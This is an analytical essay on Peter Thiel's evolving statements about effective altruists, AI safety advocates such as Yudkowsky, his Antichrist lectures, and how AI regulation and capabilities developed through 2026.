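Thiel develops this at length in the Hoover interview, which is the source of his best-known sentence on the subject. Hoover recorded it on 8 October 2024 and released it that December as the second part of a conversation with the broadcaster Peter Robinson. Robinson had quoted the French thinker René Girard, Thiel's teacher at Stanford, who wrote that the Antichrist boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity only promised. Thiel agreed and said the Antichrist probably "presents as a great humanitarian", as "an extremely great philanthropist, as an effective altruist".

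Thiel was describing a disguise the Antichrist might use, which would work only if people admired what it imitated. He was not calling effective altruists the Antichrist. He went on to say that such things are "not simply anti-Christian" and go wrong when they are too closely combined with state power. As an example, he said it is good to act like the Good Samaritan, who helped a stranger, but that forcing everyone to do so is nearly the opposite.

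Other parts of Thiel's argument do bring effective altruists closer to the role of Antichrist. Effective altruists warn of catastrophe, and many want governments to restrain AI for safety. If the Antichrist is whoever gains power by such warnings, they are obvious candidates. But so is anyone who warns, even correctly, of a danger that only governments can deal with.

At Hoover, Thiel also explained why he uses such strange language. In his view, people offered "one world or none" will choose one world because the alternative is unacceptable, while "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both options sound terrible, so people look for a third. He therefore considers the biblical version more hopeful, although it "sounds crazier". He added that people talk freely about Armageddon but find any mention of the Antichrist bizarre, and concluded that they should be "way more worried about the Antichrist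 because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a good reason to give a problem more attention, and effective altruists use it when choosing causes, but it does not make the problem more likely or more serious.

In both interviews Thiel cited 1 Thessalonians 5:3, his main biblical text, for the claim that the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", but the verse is doubtful support for it. Paul warns there that destruction will come suddenly while people are saying that all is peaceful and safe. He does not mention the Antichrist, and the verse is usually read to mean that most people will feel secure and be taken by surprise. The ESV Study Bible connects it with Jeremiah 6:14, where false prophets promise peace when there is none. On that reading the AI doomers are more like Jeremiah, and the false comfort comes from those who tell people not to worry. Thiel's claim that scripture identifies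 the danger depends on the verse, though his political argument does not.

### Whether slowing AI takes a world state

Effective altruists do not generally propose a world state. Many of them want safety tests, national laws or treaties, and some people close to the movement build AI themselves. After OpenAI's board fired Altman, it discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees over similar concerns. According to Sutskever's testimony, reported by Rocket Drew in The Information, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", and the deal could have put its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. A board that simply wanted to stop large language models would hardly have considered handing the company to another firm that made them.

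Yudkowsky wanted much stricter controls than most people worried about AI. His 2023 article in Time called for international agreements, a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and tracking of the specialised chips that training requires. Enforcing even these measures would mean monitoring chips and large data centres, which is far easier than monitoring every keystroke.

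Thiel could reasonably reply that the agreement would bind people who had never consented to it, since Yudkowsky was willing to have countries outside it bombed if they built a forbidden data centre. Yudkowsky also expected that the limit on computing power would have to fall as programmers learned to train models with less of it, and each reduction would bring more machines under supervision. If a dangerous AI could one day run on an ordinary computer, inspectors would need something close to the surveillance Thiel fears. Control of AI can begin without a world state, but it might become steadily more intrusive.

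Thiel himself gave a counterexample in Miami. An audience member asked why nobody was carrying out daring biological experiments in countries with looser rules. Thiel answered that the FDA, the American food and drug regulator, has "a global stranglehold on everything". Most governments are unwilling to be more permissive than the FDA, and companies have much less reason to develop a drug they cannot sell in America. So by Thiel's own description, one national agency slows a technology worldwide without a world government or global police.

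AI may be harder to hold back in this way, because an army that wants a new weapon doesn't need American customers as a drug company does. Thiel might also say that an agency with worldwide power is already part of the world state. But then he would be using the term for something much milder than totalitarian rule, and he would need a separate argument that such an agency leads to totalitarian rule.

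### How powerful AI would have to be

Thiel's preference for AI over the people trying to stop it also depends on how powerful AI turns out to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict global controls would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 2% but add a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the controls are worth having, because they lower the total risk from 10% to about 7%. But if the chance of catastrophe was only 1% and the controls would cut it to 0.2%, they would raise the total risk to about 5%, and Thiel would be right to oppose them. He agrees that the risk from AI is real, but he doesn't say in either interview how large he thinks it is.

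He does give a reason to think that stopping AI would be harmful. At Hoover he said that dangerous technologies are in some sense "even more dangerous not to do", because without growth people fight over a fixed amount of wealth and politics becomes more authoritarian. This argument relies on his stagnation thesis, since halting AI would end growth only if hardly anything else were growing. Yet in Miami he objected to the idea that AI is "the only technology that matters", and called this narrowing a symptom of stagnation. If societies can revive progress in medicine, energy and transport, as he wants, they can slow AI down and still grow.

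A very powerful AI poses a different problem for Thiel, because whoever controlled it might use it to set up the world state he fears. He saw part of this problem when he told Cowen that AI seemed to favour large organisations and asked whether it was "a very centralizing technology". He also wondered whether an AI under the Chinese Communist Party would be good at convincing people that "the party is God". He hoped people could push the technology in a better direction, but did not say how.

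Thiel's answer in 2007, to let a free country win the race, would not remove the danger. When Robinson asked him at Hoover whether America was the power that holds the Antichrist back or a candidate for the Antichrist, Thiel called it "a natural candidate for both".

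## Thiel's view in late 2024 that the effective altruists were winning the argument

Thiel said that effective altruists were beating his own side, six months after suggesting that they were doing what the Chinese Communist Party wanted. He said this about three hours into an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast released on 16 August 2024. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, published a lightly edited transcript of the passages on AI in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024).

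### What Thiel told Joe Rogan

Rogan had just predicted that AI would become a superior form of life and that humans were "on the way out". Thiel thought it more likely that a company would promise something wonderful, cut corners, and let the project go badly wrong. He recognised this as the argument of the effective altruists, who, he said, see the promises as "fake corporate propaganda" and conclude that governments must regulate AI globally. Thiel shared their suspicion, but "global compute governance", or international control of the computing power that AI needs, sounded "even worse" to him.

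A little later, Thiel said, "I don't like the Effective Altruist people, I don't like the luddites," but "this time around they are winning the arguments". He used Dr Strangelove, the mad nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, to represent the scientist who might blow up the world, and Greta Thunberg to represent the activist who would make everyone ride a bicycle to save it. Because people worry about Strangelove and not about Greta, Thiel expected the AI equivalent of Greta to be "surprisingly powerful". He predicted of AI, "It's gonna be outlawed, it's gonna be regulated".

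He thought computing had escaped this fate because it was "mostly inert". What happens on the internet mostly stays there, so governments regulated it lightly. Once AI affects the physical world, people may want something like the FDA to control it. Rogan objected that government agencies regulate badly. Thiel replied that they are very good at stopping things, and that people put up with this because they remember thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. One of Pace's readers pointed out that the FDA's good work on thalidomide came before its standards became stricter, so the episode is weak evidence for the stricter standards.

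Thiel also blamed his own side, saying that the pro-AI people in Silicon Valley were doing "a pretty bad job" of convincing anyone that AI would be good for the average person. He said that if humans were heading for the glue factory like old horses, "that probably makes me want to become a luddite too". He thought that if this was the most positive story anyone could tell, "the glue factory is getting shut down", meaning that the public would stop AI before it replaced them.

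The glue-factory remark is still a concession, because Thiel was saying that he would probably oppose AI too if he expected the glue factory, and Yudkowsky expects something at least as bad. On that basis, the two men disagree much more about what AI will do than about how to treat a technology that would make people disposable.

Thiel had made a similar concession earlier in the interview, when he explained why nuclear power stalled. He blamed India's 1974 bomb test, which showed how easily a country could turn civilian reactor technology into weapons. In his account, policing every reactor would have required a world government, so America regulated new plants until they were too expensive to build. Pace's readers disputed the history, and one argued that enriching uranium is a bigger danger than running reactors. Thiel also said that stagnation had been "partially protective", and that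 the world might have blown itself up by now if every technology had kept accelerating. Effective altruists make much the same case for slowing down AI.

He was also less sure about China than he had been in Miami. The Communist Party cares above all about control, he said, so it might slow AI down. Even if AI had an 80% chance of strengthening the party's grip, the party might find a 20% chance of weakening it too risky. China was possibly "not even in the running", he said, so AI "could still be stopped". Thiel called all this speculative and offered counterarguments. Pace admired him for making the best case he could against a race with China, despite his investments in AI companies. The guess about China's position now looks wrong. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and the best Chinese models are now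 only months behind the American ones.

### The Hoover interview

Thiel repeated his view on 8 October 2024, in the first part of his interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution. He said he was "not on the Luddite side", but that if he had to score the Silicon Valley debate, "the effective altruists are winning the argument".

This time Thiel explained the argument, which was that AI has "a lot of dangerous corner cases", meaning unusual situations in which it may fail or do harm, and that people should be careful because nobody quite knows how it will work. His example was an armed drone. An enemy can jam the link to its human operator, which gives armies a reason to let the drone act on its own. Some of these weapons favour whoever strikes first, and America and China are already in an arms race.

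This argument is much more modest than Yudkowsky's, which is entirely about an AI far more intelligent than people. Thiel dismissed the idea of a "godlike intelligence" as "futuristic transhumanist nonsense". Someone could accept everything Thiel said about drones and still think Yudkowsky completely wrong. Thiel was crediting the effective altruists with the part of their case that many people outside the movement accept.

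He then criticised the worriers for "not being apocalyptic enough". He said most of them fear only one thing. The nuclear campaigners talk about bombs, and Thunberg about the climate. He wanted to put them all in a room to fight over which risks matter most. He again listed world government among the risks, and this time he said outright that "you can't reverse it".

The complaint fits single-issue campaigners, but effective altruists have compared these risks for years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament much like the fight Thiel wanted, in which specialists and skilled forecasters argued over the numbers for months but persuaded each other very little.

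### What "winning" meant

When Thiel told Rogan that the effective altruists were winning the argument, he was mostly talking about its effect on public opinion and policy, rather than its soundness. He introduced the verdict as his "read on the cultural-social vibe", called the frightening story "way more compelling", and went straight on to predict regulation. At Hoover he came closer to judging the argument's merits when he set it out and said there was "a logic to a lot of these things". But he still opposed what he thought the effective altruists wanted.

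Pace took the remark as good news. He quoted an old joke about a Jewish man who prefers the Nazi newspaper because he reads only about disasters in Jewish newspapers, while in the Nazi one he reads that Jews control everything. Pace was "somewhat pleasantly surprised" to hear this from a major AI investor, and wrote that winning arguments was his main way of trying to change the world.

The joke also suggests a reason for caution, since the Nazi newspaper is heartening only because it is wrong, and people who feel besieged tend to overrate their opponents. On 29 September 2024, between Thiel's two interviews, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, which many effective altruists had supported and which would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models, so if they were winning, they were not yet getting laws passed.

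### Has anyone outlawed AI?

Thiel's forecast of regulation looked even worse in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety. It looks better now because the US government has far more control over advanced AI than it did in 2024, though no major government has outlawed it.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described how this happened. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare regards the result as licensing in practice,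 although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

That is close to the FDA for AI that Thiel imagined, though much quicker. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, while a new drug usually takes years to reach the market. It is also hard to see this as a victory for effective altruists, because the administration that did it still opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Trump told foreign leaders in November, according to Bloomberg.

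Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles drug regulation, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and sets no binding federal safety standards.

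The states have mostly chosen disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and that New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the European Union amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment outlawed AI apps that make fake nude pictures of people.

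Thiel was right that governments would regulate AI more, but they have not stopped it the way they stopped new nuclear plants. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November 2026. Thiel gave no date for his prediction, and it could still come true, especially if Schiff's bill passes.

### Is AI like the internet of the late 1990s?

At Hoover, Robinson asked whether AI was a turning point as important as 1945. Thiel compared it to something smaller, saying that in the world of computers, AI was "on par with the Internet in the late 90s".

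In mathematics, that estimate now looks much too low. The internet of the late 1990s helped mathematicians exchange papers but did not prove theorems. Thiel had complained in the same interview that mathematicians no longer understood each other's work, and he looked back to David Hilbert, who set a list of problems for the 20th century. That list included the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which an AI-assisted proof settled in November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with at most four in any earlier year.

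AI has also changed programming. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude.

Thiel's comparison is more accurate for the economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier, more slowly than in most of the late 1990s. Thiel judges progress largely by living standards, and by that measure he can fairly say that AI has not ended the stagnation.

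But Yudkowsky's argument depends on what AI can do, not on whether it makes people richer. Solving problems that stumped mathematicians for more than 160 years makes it harder to dismiss the idea of much greater intelligence as nonsense, though it does not show that an AI would harm anyone.

### "Someone like Greta or Eliezer"

In September 2025 Thiel began a series of four private lectures on the Antichrist at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club. According to Michaelson's *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, tickets cost $200 and the organisers banned phones. Someone recorded the lectures anyway, and The Washington Post reported on the audio that October.

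The most quoted line comes from the opening lecture on 15 September, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes it in context. Thiel returned to the two figures he had used with Rogan. He said the Antichrist would have been a Dr Strangelove in the 17th or 18th century, but in the 21st "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which draws on Reason's own copy of the recordings, adds that in the next lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

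Thiel was describing a type of person, and a legionnaire is a follower, so he did not say that Yudkowsky is the Antichrist. But he misdescribed what Yudkowsky wants. Yudkowsky had recently written in The Atlantic that an international treaty should stop the race for superintelligence, which is very different from stopping all science. His book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out the day after Thiel's opening lecture. Yudkowsky has made no widely reported reply to Thiel.

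Thiel's view in late 2024 that the effective altruists were winning the argument makes his lectures on the Antichrist easier to understand. An Antichrist who rises by warning of catastrophe has to persuade people, so Thiel would have had little reason to fear the doomers if he had thought they were losing.

In 2024 Thiel treated the effective altruists as opponents with a reasonable case about drones, but his treatment of them later changed. Lichtenberg (2026) objects in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that his new language closes the debate, because nobody can discuss a rule about AI in good faith with people they regard as the Antichrist's soldiers. Lichtenberg also finds it convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses, including the surveillance company Palantir. This resemblance is a reason to be wary of Thiel's theory,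 but he was already warning against a "totalitarian world-state" in 2007.

### Pope Leo and the Nashville lectures

Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. He also wrote two essays on the subject with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things. By the summer he had found a more powerful opponent than Yudkowsky in Pope Leo XIV, who had published an encyclical on AI in May. Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel, speaking at the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation.

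Constantin (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*, quoted Thiel's reason for this view: "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope." He had made the same complaint about effective altruists in Miami. But he had also told Rogan that the party might restrain AI to protect its own power, and it could do that without listening to the pope.

Thiel gave four more lectures in Nashville that autumn. Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, complained that some six hours of talks never delivered what they promised. Politico obtained recordings from 28 September and 5 October, and Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reported Thiel's remarks on AI. Thiel told the audience that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", which is almost what he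 had told Altman over dinner in 2023. He also accused Barack Obama and the pope of attacking AI because it is "politically unpopular" and they wanted to be popular. In the reported passages he blamed only the critics, whereas in 2024 he had put some of the blame on Silicon Valley for failing to tell ordinary people why AI would be good for them.

By then the heads of the leading AI companies were moving away from Thiel's position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Musk and Altman backed the call, though Altman had dismissed Thiel's warning about effective altruists three years earlier. Unless they expect a slowdown to hurt their rivals more, these men have a lot to lose from one, and their support is better evidence that the worriers were winning than anything Thiel could have cited in 2024.
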